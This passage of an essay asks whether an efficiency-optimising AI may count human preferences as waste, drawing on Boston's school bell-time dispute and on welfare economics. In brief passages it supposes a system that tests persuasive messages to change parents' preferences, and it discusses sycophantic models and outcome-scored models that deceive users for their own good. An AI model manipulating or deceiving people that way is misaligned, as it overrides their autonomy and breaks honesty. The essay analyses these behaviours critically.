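# Whether an AI that optimises a society's efficiency may count human preferences as inefficiencies

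## What it means to count a preference as an inefficiency, with a school timetable as the example

Optimisation is the search, usually by computer, for the arrangement that scores best on a given formula. Engineers use it to arrange objects that have no preferences, such as pipelines and ship cargo. Public authorities also use it to plan services for people, whose preferences often take time or money to satisfy, or reduce output. For example, a commuter may want a seat, and a village may want to keep its half-empty school. Anyone who tells a machine to make a society more efficient has to decide how it should handle such preferences, and in particular whether it may treat them as waste. That is a question for ethics and for welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks social arrangements as better or worse. Artificial intelligence has made the question matter in practice, because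 a program can now redesign a whole city's service in half an hour, and someone must first define what counts as an improvement.

Between 2016 and 2018, the public school district of Boston, Massachusetts, faced a small version of this question in a dispute over when lessons should begin. The program at the centre of the dispute solved a problem in applied mathematics. It was not a chatbot and formed no plans of its own. Its equations are published, so readers can see where parents' wishes appear in them.

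### Buses, bells and a formula

Boston's schools start at different hours because buses are expensive. In 1990 the district sorted them into three groups, which began at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so that a single bus could serve up to three schools in one morning. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that the district never enforced its own rule that the groups trade places every five years, so most of the 1990 times were still in place a generation later. By then transport took up more than a tenth of a $1 billion budget. About 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although paediatricians advise against starting before 8:30 for teenagers, whose body clocks shift at puberty. Elementary schools started later in wealthier neighbourhoods than in poorer ones.

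In the winter of 2016 the district launched a competition for a better way to plan its buses, and these three researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Their first program planned only the routes. It assigned each child to a stop, linked the stops into trips, drew up several alternative sets of trips for each school, and then picked the citywide combination that needed the fewest buses. Its solution used 530 buses, compared with the 650 that human planners had used. The district was cautious and took 50 buses off the road in the autumn of 2017, which saved about $5 million a year while the average ride stayed at roughly 23 minutes.

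All of that saving came from better routes, with the school day left as it was. Larger savings lay in the start times. With a free choice of times, the researchers found a solution that needed only 450 buses. But nobody at the district wanted a timetable that served buses alone, so the second program had to weigh several goals together. It looked for the timetable that makes this sum as small as possible:

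w₁C₁(t) + w₂C₂(t) + … + wₙCₙ(t)

Here t stands for a complete timetable, with one start time for each school. Each C measures how badly that timetable does on one goal, for instance by counting the high school students who start before 8:00. Each w is a *weight*, a number the district's policymakers choose to set how much that goal counts. The formula is an *objective function*, which is a formula whose value an optimiser tries to make as large or as small as possible.

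The costs are calculated from two kinds of number. One measures how much a school dislikes a particular hour. The other applies to a pair of schools and is low when a bus can finish at one and reach the other with little idle time. Changing one school's hour therefore affects its neighbours, because the buses that served them may no longer fit. The program starts from some timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds the best hours for those while keeping the rest fixed, and repeats this until nothing improves.

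A weight works as an exchange rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each bus adds 1 to the sum and each high school student with an early start adds 0.02. The program will then give forty-nine students an early start to save one bus, but it will add a bus to spare fifty-one students one. Whoever chose 0.02 set that trade-off, whether or not they realised it.

### What the parents said they wanted

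In the autumn of 2016 the district surveyed parents and school staff, online and by telephone, and they rated every quarter-hour between 7:00 and 9:30 from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). Bertsimas and his co-authors explain in their technical appendix how those ratings became a number that an optimiser can use. Each step of the conversion involves a judgment about whose wishes matter and how much.

Some people mark everything high and others mark everything low, so the analysts rescaled the answers to make each person's favourite hour score 1 and their least favourite 0. This common correction kept people's rankings but lost most of what they had tried to convey about how much the hours mattered to them. A father might give 8:30 a seven and 7:15 a six because he can manage either, while a mother gives 8:30 a seven and 7:15 a one because she would lose a job if school started early. If those are their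 highest and lowest marks, their rescaled answers are identical.

The analysts then averaged the answers at each school, giving a parent twice the weight of a staff member, a ratio the district chose. Because some schools had returned very few answers, the team steadied the averages by adding three "dummy parents" to every school, each with the average preferences of all the parents who had replied across the city. At a school with three real replies from parents and none from staff, half of the score would come from this citywide average. Response rates were lower at schools with many disadvantaged pupils, so those schools' scores depended more on the citywide average. According to the appendix, the survey could not show whether richer and poorer households want different hours for their younger children.

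The survey showed that no timetable would please everyone. Most people liked a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but preferences varied widely even within a single school. At the Boston Renaissance elementary school, which started at 7:30, only 17% of parents named that time as their favourite. When the team plotted the preference score against the number of buses, they found that each additional point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars.

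The district concluded that the average score was not worth maximising, since every start time at every school would have supporters and critics. It turned to broader aims on which people seemed to agree: having more high school students start after 8:00 and fewer elementary pupils leave after 4:00, giving priority to schools with many special-education pupils, and spending transport savings in the classroom. It also considered fairness between groups in pursuing these aims. On 6 December 2017 the School Committee voted unanimously for a policy of optimising such criteria.

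The resulting timetable did very well by those criteria. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The abstract of *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* estimates that the timetable would free an extra $12 million each year, while the MIT team's paper estimates up to $18 million. These gains required new hours for about 85% of the schools, with a median change of one hour, according to the same abstract.

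### The protests, and two ways to read them

The new hours came out on 7 December, the day after the vote. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) cites a count by the office of Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, showing that 17 elementary schools faced a change of two hours or more. An online petition against the plan gathered nearly 9,000 signatures. The Dorchester Reporter's *At BPS bell time meetings, pleas for compassion and incorporating feedback* describes a public meeting where Jovani Fox, a single parent with a five-year-old, worked out how a move in start time from 9:30 to 7:15 would affect her household. Her daughter would have to wake at 5:00, school would end at 1:15, and Fox would need to pay for care until 6:00.

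Superintendent Tommy Chang paused the plan and held ten public meetings. He shelved it on 22 December and told families in a letter that the changes had disrupted their schedules more than the district intended, as GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reported. The district kept the new bus routes.

On one reading of these events, privileged families blocked a fairer plan. Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, had helped to edit and sign a newspaper article against the new times, but changed his mind after Delarue and Martin asked for a meeting and he met the three researchers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito (2018) recalls that they showed him a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all of them were white, in a district where white families make up about 15% of the total. The old timetable had favoured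 such families. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that 39% of white students started between 8:00 and 9:00, a higher share than in any other group, and that the plan would have raised that share to about 54% in every major racial group. Ito believed that people who understood what the program was optimising for would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole.

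The photograph is weak evidence, though, because it shows who could get to a meeting, not whom the plan would harm. Organisations that speak for the families the plan was meant to help also opposed it. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other groups welcomed later start times for high schools but condemned the rest of the plan. More than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils would be given the disfavoured start times, before 8:00 or after 9:00. The groups argued that these pupils' parents more often hold low-wage jobs with fixed hours and can less easily pay for afternoon care, so even an equal share of the changes would harm them more.

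The district's figures lend this some support. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) reports that Chang told the School Committee that 10% of white pupils, 27% of Latino pupils and 31% of Black pupils then started before 8:00, and that under the plan just under half of the elementary pupils in each group would. The gap would close because more young children in every group would start early. Goodman's figures look better for the plan because they cover students of all ages, including the high school students who got many of the better start times, as the plan intended.

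The other reading is that nobody had asked families about the change they were about to face. In the Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, parents who worked with the Boston Education Justice Alliance argued that a majority had supported later high schools, but the district never asked whether they would accept earlier elementary schools in return. Taken literally, the claim that nobody asked is a little unfair, since parents could mark 7:15 on the survey along with every other hour, but the survey had no question about the trade. One mother told the School Committee, "you asked us what we wanted. And you went ahead with what you wanted." The consultation reached some 10,000 people, but it had not let families see what their own child's day would look like or try other settings of the program.

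That complaint is a fairly accurate account of what happened. The district collected preferences, found them costly to satisfy, and replaced them with aims that were popular in the abstract. Agreement on the aims did not extend to the timetable, because the aims did not specify how much any one household might have to give up. Bertsimas and his co-authors defend the method as a way to decide by a standard the community has agreed to instead of by the whims of interest groups. But the community had agreed only to a list of goals. Most people did not learn how those goals had been weighted to produce the timetable, or what it would require of their own family, until 7 December or later.

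Both readings can be true, since a well-placed minority may have been the loudest and still have been right that no one had consulted them on what mattered. Goodman also leaves open the possibility that the change was unacceptable to too many families, however well the district explained it. Optimisation itself does not seem to have been the obstacle, since San Francisco later redesigned its start times with similar tools and now saves more than $5 million a year, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

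### What the two sides thought a timetable was for

The two sides disagreed partly because people hold different views about what makes one timetable better than another. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. Someone who cares about welfare will give full weight to the evidence on teenage sleep, even if a teenager would rather start at 7:15 and be free by two. Someone who judges a timetable by how well it satisfies preferences will look first at the survey. *Autonomy* is a person's standing and ability to direct their own life by their own judgment. Someone who values autonomy would think part of Fox's grievance still stood even if the new hours were proved good for her daughter, because it concerned who gets to arrange her family's day. *Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values, which conflict and do not reduce to one. A pluralist will doubt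 that sleep, fairness, family evenings and bus money have a true exchange rate for the weights to express.

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, and one can look for it in what people say, what they choose, or what they would hold on reflection. In Boston the three sources gave different results. Parents said in the survey that they cared about start times. Officials noted that parents ranked start times only in the middle of the list of what matters in picking a school, which suggests that their choices would show a weaker preference. Ito appealed to what people would have thought if they had understood the trade-offs. An optimiser meant to serve what people want has to choose one of these as its input, and that choice affects how good the plan looks.

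### Three measures of efficiency

When officials call a timetable inefficient they may mean any of three things, and the place of preferences differs in each.

*Productive efficiency* is output per unit of input, regardless of what anyone prefers. The new bus routes are a clear gain by this measure because fewer vehicles carried the same children without lengthening the average ride. For start times, the benchmark is 450 buses, and every bus above that number is waste. If the extra buses run because parents like an 8:30 start, their preference causes the waste and is, in this ordinary sense, an inefficiency.

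Whether a preference for a later bus counts as an inefficiency depends on how the output was described beforehand. If the output is "pupils delivered to school", a bus at 6:30 delivers as much as a bus at 8:00. If it is "pupils delivered at an hour their families can manage", the early bus delivers less, and some of the supposed waste contributed to the output. An official cannot choose between these descriptions by counting buses.

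Pareto efficiency, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, works in the opposite way. A timetable is Pareto-inefficient if there is a feasible alternative that everyone ranks at least as high and at least one person ranks higher. Switching to that alternative would be a *Pareto improvement*. People's rankings are the standard for judging the timetable, so a preference cannot itself count as an inefficiency under this measure.

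Suppose a mother prefers her son's school to start at 9:30, which requires one extra bus. Starting at 7:15 would save the bus, but because she would like that less, the change is not a Pareto improvement, and the extra bus does not make the current timetable inefficient by that measure. Now suppose the district runs a campaign that persuades her to favour early mornings, and everyone else is either indifferent or glad of the money saved. The same change is now a Pareto improvement. But the campaign did not remove an inefficiency, since there was none under her old preference. It created one by changing her preference, and that inefficiency will last until the school starts earlier. A system that reported the campaign itself as an efficiency gain would be using some other measure, most likely the number of buses.

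Starting early would save a bus, which might free enough money to pay the mother a sum she would gladly accept in exchange. The 9:30 arrangement would then be Pareto-inefficient, since everyone could be better off with the early start and the payment together. But the fault would lie in the arrangement, which misses this trade. Her preference for 9:30 would stay the same, and it would determine how much she needed to be paid.

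The Pareto measure protects people, but it also rules out almost every change. In a city with 125 interlocking schools, almost any change to the timetable will displease someone, and the measure takes no account of how the present timetable came about. Boston's old timetable gave later starts to richer neighbourhoods, and under a strict Pareto rule any one family there could have kept it in place for ever.

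Economists therefore often use a looser test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change is a *Kaldor–Hicks improvement* if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The Boston plan may well have passed this test. According to figures from Johannah Haney, a parent, in *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered*, after-school care at one elementary school cost $325 a month per child. At that price, $12 million would pay for about 3,700 places over a ten-month school year, or fewer if the earlier bell meant more hours of care each afternoon. Whether that would have been enough depends on how many families needed care and how much compensation they would have accepted for lost sleep and changed working hours. The district had in any case earmarked the money for classrooms.

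The Kaldor–Hicks test measures preferences by the amounts of money people would pay or accept, so each preference counts but can be outweighed. The test can find a timetable inefficient when it survives because some families object to its replacement. The inefficiency is then in the timetable, though an impatient official may say it is the objectors. A familiar worry is that a poor family can offer little money to keep a convenient hour, so its preference counts for less than a rich family's equally urgent one.

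A preference can therefore be an inefficiency only if the measure of efficiency was defined without reference to preferences, as productive efficiency is. Under the Pareto measure, calling a preference an inefficiency makes no sense. Under Kaldor–Hicks, a preference can be outweighed by others, but it still counts in judging what is efficient.

### Constraints and what they cost

An optimiser can trade a weighted goal against others, but every solution must meet a *constraint*, however much breaking it would improve the objective. In Boston, every school had to have exactly one start time, no child could spend more than a set maximum time on the bus, and a pupil in a wheelchair had to have a bus with a lift. A plan that saved forty buses but left one such pupil without a suitable bus would have been invalid.

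Constraints still limit how good the result can be. The *shadow price* of a constraint is how much the objective would improve if one relaxed the constraint by one unit. In smooth problems it is a derivative, but when the problem involves whole buses, one has to solve it twice, with the limit at two different values, and compare the answers.

This proved useful in Boston, where the district had for years expected pupils of any age to walk up to half a mile to their bus stop. Officials wanted a shorter walk for younger children and for those in unsafe neighbourhoods, and the program showed that a lower limit for younger children would cost very little. K-12 Dive reported that the district then changed its policy, and most students now walk no more than a fifth of a mile. The calculation supported what families wanted, because the old limit had made children walk much farther than the budget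 required.

The district could have made a similar calculation for the bell times. Wu demanded that no school face a change of more than an hour from one year to the next. The district could have run the program with that constraint set at 60 minutes and again at 75, and the difference would be the price of protecting families from the extra quarter of an hour. If it were $2 million, an invented figure, that would be worth knowing, but it would not show that the limit was a mistake. A shadow price is measured in units of the objective, and the objective leaves out what the limit is there to protect. When an official or a system instructed to cut costs searches a list of shadow prices for savings, the conditions that guard people's lives from disruption will be near the top and will look like expensive obstacles.

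### Four things an optimiser can do with a preference

The Boston formula could handle a parent's wish in several ways, and more are easy to imagine. They fall into four types, and the word "inefficiency" tends to obscure the differences between them.

*Pricing* a preference means trading it off at a rate. The MIT team did this when it turned survey marks into costs and plotted satisfaction against the number of buses. A priced preference can still be outweighed, as it generally would have been in Boston, but someone can name what outweighed it. The parent can ask what the rate was and argue for a different one. Pluralists doubt that a correct rate exists.

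*Discounting* gives a preference less weight because it is mistaken or harmful. Some families complained that later high schools would end too late for jobs and sport. An analyst might count those complaints at half strength, on the ground that teenagers underrate the effects of lost sleep. Something close to this happened at the Henderson school in Dorchester, where about 42% of pupils have special needs and the plan moved the start time from 8:30 to 7:15. Parents were appalled. Officials told them, according to the Dorchester Reporter, that early hours would suit such pupils better, partly because the early buses were more reliable. The officials' view of what was good for the children conflicted with what the parents wanted for them. The double weight for parents in the survey was different, because the district had decided that parents' say should count for more, though no one thought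 the teachers mistaken.

A system could also raise a satisfaction score by *changing* preferences, which means altering them so that they no longer stand in the way of the timetable. A hypothetical system might send every parent messages about the joys of the early morning, test which ones soften opposition, and keep those. The Boston program could not do this, because it had no way to contact parents and treated their answers as fixed numbers. The district's real efforts to persuade were different. Officials said afterwards that families needed more engagement to understand the trade-offs, and the *Boston Globe* later published a simulation that let readers change the priorities and see the results. A parent who uses such a tool may come to accept a 7:15 start, or may find a better plan and campaign for it. An objective that counts only complaints would treat her acceptance the same as that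 of a parent worn down by the messages.

*Leaving out* a preference means giving it no term in the formula. Many families wanted above all to keep the school hours they had built their jobs and child care around. The MIT team's appendix shows that an optimiser can include this preference simply by penalising any time that differs from the present one, and lists this penalty among the possibilities the team explored with the district. But the preference is not among the main aims the district drew from its consultation. Ito likewise notes that the team could have added constraints against extreme cases, such as a school day that ends at 1:30. A preference left out of the formula has no rate for anyone to dispute, and the optimiser will sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain elsewhere. Leaving a preference out takes no decision, so the omission is not a sign of malice. The wishes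 of families who did not answer the survey were left out in much the same way and replaced by an average.

### Preference, disagreement and corruption

People who want a society to run more smoothly often group costly preferences, disagreement and cheating together as obstacles. The Boston case helps to distinguish them.

A preference belongs to one person. Fox would have hers even if she were the only parent in the city. *Disagreement* is a relation between people's judgments, so it takes at least two people. It is also narrower than conflict. Most Boston parents preferred the same hours, between 8:00 and 8:30, and they clashed because the buses could not serve every school at once, not because they disagreed. The district and the civil-rights groups did disagree, because both had seen the racial breakdown and they judged differently what fairness requires. More buses would have eased the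 clash over hours but would not have changed either side's idea of fairness.

*Corruption* is an official's abuse of public office for private gain, and it is wrong because it breaches the duty that comes with the office. None of the accounts of the Boston dispute includes an allegation of corruption, so this example is invented. A planner takes money from a bus contractor to keep fifty unneeded buses on the road. This wastes buses, but the act would be just as corrupt if the bribe had come from a firm that wanted fewer of them, even though the productive measure would then have recorded a gain.

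Pressure from well-connected people is also different from corruption. Bertsimas and his co-authors complain that when a district changes its hours piecemeal, the most vocal schools may benefit the most. That may well be unfair, and it is a good reason to look at the whole city at once. But a parent who shouts at a meeting has no office to abuse. A system that treated loud objection as a sign of corruption would have flagged the petition's signatories along with the bribed planner, and could not have distinguished them using the bus figures alone.

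## The case for discounting preferences that make people worse off

Boston's officials discounted a preference when they told parents that an early start would suit their children better than the hour the parents wanted. Welfarists defend this practice in principle. They judge a policy by how well people's lives go under it, and they treat preferences as evidence of what makes those lives go well. This evidence is usually good because most people know more about their own lives than any planner does. But people also act on false beliefs, give in to cravings, and stop wanting things they have never been able to get. A planner who satisfies such preferences may leave people worse off.

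### True preferences and manifest ones

The economist John Harsanyi developed an influential version of this view. As a utilitarian, he thought the best policy was the one that produced the most utility across society, but he measured utility by preferences instead of pleasure. His *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* distinguishes a person's *manifest* preferences from their *true* ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour, and they may rest on factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi argued that only true preferences should count towards social utility.

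His later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment. B would do almost nothing for him, and A is the right drug. Ron's actual preference is for B, but he would prefer A if he knew the medical facts. A doctor who gives him A overrides his request but helps him get well, which is what he wants.

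Ron's case is easy because he and the doctor share a goal. Addiction is harder, and Harsanyi limited the power of experts to decide what is good for the addict. Under his principle of preference autonomy, the final test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants. If an addict thinks carefully, decides to quit, seeks medical help and then gives in to the craving, quitting is his informed preference. But if he decides to carry on after thinking just as carefully, Harsanyi accepted that carrying on is better for him. Harsanyi also cited Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly in torment. A system built on this principle could not discount Freud's choice merely because most patients want the drug.

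Other welfarists hold that health or friendship is good for people whether or not they would want it on reflection. Harsanyi assumes less, because he corrects a person's preferences only by appeal to that person's other preferences.

Harsanyi made one exception. He argued that preferences arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice should not count, even if they survive every correction, because utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is disregarded. Harsanyi conceded that he lacked a satisfactory general theory of which interests are legitimate. The exception also has a different basis from the rest of his view, since discounting Ron's request is for Ron's benefit, whereas ignoring a sadist's wishes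 protects someone else.

### Laundering preferences

The usual name for this kind of filtering comes from *Laundering preferences*, by the political philosopher Robert Goodin. He observes that a theory based only on amounts of utility cannot distinguish the utility of feeding a starving person from the utility of indulging that person's sadism. One remedy is to filter the outputs of a decision. For example, a government can count every preference, including hostile ones, and then use rights to forbid certain results. Goodin preferred to filter the inputs, so that hostile preferences are never counted.

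In a hypothetical district, a thousand residents would each gain 1 unit of utility from keeping out ten families of another religion, and each family would lose 50. Exclusion would therefore raise total utility by 500. Adding a right to live where one likes as a constraint would prevent the exclusion, but its shadow price, the 500 units forgone by respecting it, would make protecting the families look like a loss to society. If the planner instead leaves the residents' hostility out of the sum from the start, exclusion lowers total utility by 500, and protecting the families no longer appears as a loss.

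Goodin's own reason for filtering inputs was close to this. He thought public institutions injure people's dignity when they take official notice of others' contempt for them, even if a right protects those people in the end. British and American legislators may not insult one another in debate, and Goodin proposed extending that courtesy to citizens. He admitted that legislators could still vote for a racist measure if they gave no racist reasons for it, and that the rule might be a polite fiction, but he thought such symbols matter to people's self-respect.

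A computer program could apply such a filter more strictly than a parliament can, by leaving hostile preferences out of its formula. But someone must first decide which preferences are hostile. A resident who marks "strongly oppose" next to a planned hostel may dislike the people who would live there or may dread the traffic, and the mark does not show which. Whoever interprets it has considerable power over which citizens' preferences count.

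### Preferences that shrink to fit

Poverty and confinement raise a different problem because they can change what people want. An *adaptive preference* is one formed by getting used to having few options. In *Sour grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster compares it to the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He distinguishes it from other ways in which wants come to match possibilities, such as learning, when a person tries something and finds that she likes it, and deliberate character planning, when a Stoic trains himself to want less. Adaptive preferences form without the person intending it, because frustration is hard to live with.

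In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen cites a health survey conducted in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. An official who relied on these answers to allocate medical care would have given priority to the men. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had known no other way of living and had not protested about the lack of clean water until a government programme brought them together to discuss their conditions.

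In both cases, discounting people's contentment gives them a stronger claim on public money. A system that allocates money by complaints or satisfaction scores will tend to neglect people who have learned to expect little, and it will look efficient because they cost the least to satisfy. Sen and Nussbaum proposed judging policy partly by *capabilities*, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum would have governments guarantee everyone a minimum of certain capabilities, such as being able to eat enough, while leaving each person free not to use them, so that someone with enough food could still choose to fast.

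Elster's main example shows that adaptation is also a problem for anyone who equates welfare with satisfaction. Suppose that before the Industrial Revolution, villagers get a total satisfaction of 10 from a life they have never thought of leaving. Industry raises their incomes, but it raises their hopes faster, and their satisfaction falls to 8. By then they would hate to go back, and returning to the village would give them only 5. (The numbers are invented, but the ordering is Elster's.) A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must conclude that the villagers should have stayed as they were. Elster found that unacceptable because, by the same reasoning, we should solve social problems with tranquillisers. He thought that release from adaptation can be worth having even when it makes people less content, because their wants become more their own. A welfarist can accept this only by counting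 more than satisfaction as part of a good life.

Nobody can identify an adaptive preference from what is preferred alone. A farm worker who says he would rather stay in the country may have resigned himself to it, or he may like his independence. Sen observed that a worker who is reluctant to move to the city need not have a lasting dislike of it. Elster replied that this matters only if the move teaches him something. If he would prefer the country again as soon as he returned, he has merely adapted twice, and neither preference is a better guide to policy. Elster also suggested asking whether people were free to do otherwise, since a want that persists when people have alternatives cannot result from lacking them. This test is useful to a planner because it favours giving people options before deciding that they do not know what they want.

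### Taxing a mistake

Economists have a more exact way to discount a preference when people pay for something that does them less good than they expect. An *internality* is a cost that a person imposes on themselves by mistake and does not count when choosing. The standard remedy is a corrective tax, which adds that cost to the price.

A buyer who expects a benefit of 5 from a crate of soda priced at 4 will buy it. If the true benefit is 3, he ends up worse off by 1. A tax of 2, equal to his overestimate, raises the price to 6, so he doesn't buy the crate and avoids that loss. With the tax in place, he buys only when his expected benefit exceeds the pre-tax price by more than 2, which is exactly when the true benefit exceeds the pre-tax price.

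Now suppose the planner is wrong and the benefit really is 5. The same tax stops a purchase that would have left the buyer 1 better off. With these numbers, the planner has to be right more than half the time for the tax to do more good than harm. A tax is gentler than a ban, though, because a second buyer whose true benefit is 7 will still buy at 6, and the 2 he pays in tax goes to the treasury, which can spend it or return it.

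The argument depends on knowing the 3, but the buyer's purchases show only that he expected more than 4. In *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) tried to measure the gap for sugary drinks in the United States. They combined records of household purchases with a survey that tested nutrition knowledge and asked people whether they drank such drinks more often than they should. They compared ordinary households with people who knew as much as dietitians and nutritionists and reported no trouble with self-control, adjusting for differences in income, tastes and other characteristics. They estimated that the average household would buy 31 to 37% less if it had that knowledge and self-control. They put the best federal tax at between 1 and 2.1 cents per ounce, after also accounting for the health costs that drinkers pass on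 to others and the heavier burden on poorer households. A city's best tax could be as much as 60% lower, because people can shop outside the city.

This study is a serious attempt to meet the demand for evidence, and it draws partly on people's own statements that they drink too much soda. It still relies on an assumption that purchase data cannot test. Dietitians may drink less soda because they know more about nutrition, or people who never cared for soda may be more likely to become dietitians. The researchers adjusted for the tastes people reported, but they would have counted any difference in taste that the survey missed as a consumer's mistake.

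### Building the correction into an AI system

Some AI researchers now want a similar correction in the training of AI systems. Developers commonly train chatbots by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. One known result is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that the fault lies in what the models are trained towards. People say they want accurate and honest advice, but in the moment they reward advice that flatters them.

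Their alternative is a constrained optimisation. The objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, judged by results where possible. A business plan should be scored on whether the business survives, and a medical recommendation on whether the patient recovers. The system must pursue this objective accurately, honestly and lawfully, and should decline to answer when no answer meets all three constraints. Within these limits, they would let a system adapt to local customs and to a wide range of disputed values, such as whether to favour growth or conservation.

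Kazeev and Phan cite international surveys to show that popular values can fall below this floor. UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 undergo violent discipline in a given month, while about 30% of adults believe that a child needs physical punishment to be brought up properly. Kazeev and Phan also report that well-being among people under 25 has fallen over two decades in Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, which they take as a sign that rich societies do not deliver what their members say they value. The punishment figures show a wide gap between what adults do and what they endorse, which fits the idea that behaviour is a poor guide to values, but they do not show that most people worldwide hold the harmful belief. Several of the figures on bribery and personal connections record how common or useful people think these are, rather than whether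 people want them.

Kazeev and Phan give a more persuasive reason for keeping honesty out of the objective. A system scored only on results would learn to deceive people for their own good. It might exaggerate a drug's benefits to make patients more likely to take it, or overstate a runner's chance of success to keep them training for the marathon. Kazeev and Phan regard this as the mirror image of sycophancy, with deception serving the outcome instead of the user's approval. If honesty were one weighted goal among several, a large enough benefit would always outweigh it. Making honesty a constraint rules out lying whatever the benefit, though the system may still choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor does.

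They do not apply this constraint completely. A model that refused to write any sales pitch would lose its users to one that agreed, so they accept that developers will set the standard of honesty somewhat above society's and raise it as institutions allow. Under their proposal, a model may draft a persuasive pitch but not invent a testimonial. That is sensible, but it makes the constraint's strictness depend partly on commercial pressure, even if no single lie can be justified by a good result.

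Critics object that a floor chosen by researchers lacks the legitimacy of values that people have negotiated democratically. Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair procedure can produce bad norms, and that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They add that training on aggregate preferences is hardly democratic either, since it follows whichever people the developers happened to pay for ratings, whereas the public can challenge a written floor. These replies show that majorities can be wrong and that current practice has no special mandate, but not that anyone else has the authority to correct the majority.

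The proposal also leaves open what a system that redesigned a whole society would maximise. Competence takes its goal from the user, and Kazeev and Phan allow that where the goal is disputed, choosing it is a legitimate matter of values. They note that one could judge advice on education by earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. A city has no single user to choose the goal. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel similarly argued that if a system infers values from behaviour, people's choices can be mistaken, and somebody must still decide whose behaviour it should learn from.

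### Experiments with an artificial tax planner

Researchers have already let programs set taxes for simulated societies. The best-known early attempt, from the software company Salesforce, is described in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020). Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income, and learned by trial and error how to earn the most for the least labour. Another program, the planner, learned by trial and error to set income-tax rates for each tax year, and the revenue was shared equally among the workers.

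In the main experiments, the researchers chose to have the planner maximise equality multiplied by productivity, where equality was based on the spread of incomes and productivity was total income. A policy that reduced equality by a tenth therefore had to raise total income by a ninth to keep the product the same. By this measure, the taxes the planner learned did 16% better than Emmanuel Saez's formula, a leading one in tax economics, even though the workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years.

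In *LLM Economist*, a more recent successor, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate up to a hundred workers, with personal descriptions drawn from United States census statistics. Another language model, the planner, proposed the tax schedule. The researchers again chose the objective, which was the workers' total welfare. The planner improved on the Saez benchmark, and periodic votes among the simulated workers raised welfare further.

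These studies advance the search for policies, but they provide little support for discounting preferences. In the Salesforce world, the researchers wrote the workers' preferences, so they knew exactly what would make each worker better off. In the later study, the preferences came from written descriptions. The welfarist case depends on determining whether people are mistaken in what they want, and neither planner had to do that.

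### Whether there is a true preference to find

Some economists doubt that this step is possible. They use the term *preference purification* for the attempt to remove the errors from people's choices and recover what people really prefer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that it assumes each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which a faulty psychology distorts. Psychologists have found no such agent. If there is none, removing the errors leaves no underlying preferences to recover.

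*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) cites an experiment that shows why purifying preferences is worrying. Workers chose either a chocolate bar or an apple to receive a week later, and their choice depended on whether the researchers asked them early or late in the afternoon. A planner who wants to purify this preference has to decide which time of day reveals the real one, and the workers' answers give no basis for deciding. A planner who thinks apples are better for people will be tempted to treat choosing the chocolate as a mistake.

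The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what a person would rationally prefer without assuming an inner agent. He imagined a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it, sometimes binges, and regrets it every time. He argued that this is enough to show she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered that even this example makes sense only if one assumes the inner agent. Beck tries to resolve the dispute by defining purified preferences as those a person would have if she met standards of consistency that she herself accepts. This makes them a hypothetical standard, which doesn't require a hidden part of her mind to produce them.

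Beck's proposal deals with the psychological objection, but consistency alone will not always determine which preference to keep. The woman could make her preferences consistent by giving up cake, or by caring less about her health and dropping the regret. Most people would pick the first because they think health matters more, which is a judgment about her welfare as well as her logic. Welfarists can admit this, because if preferences are only evidence of how well a life goes, other evidence may help to decide between them.

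A result from AI research makes the difficulty more general. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the product of two unknowns. One is a reward function R, which states what the person wants. The other is a planner p, which states how the person turns wants into actions, including any errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and has to find a pair for which

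p(R) = π

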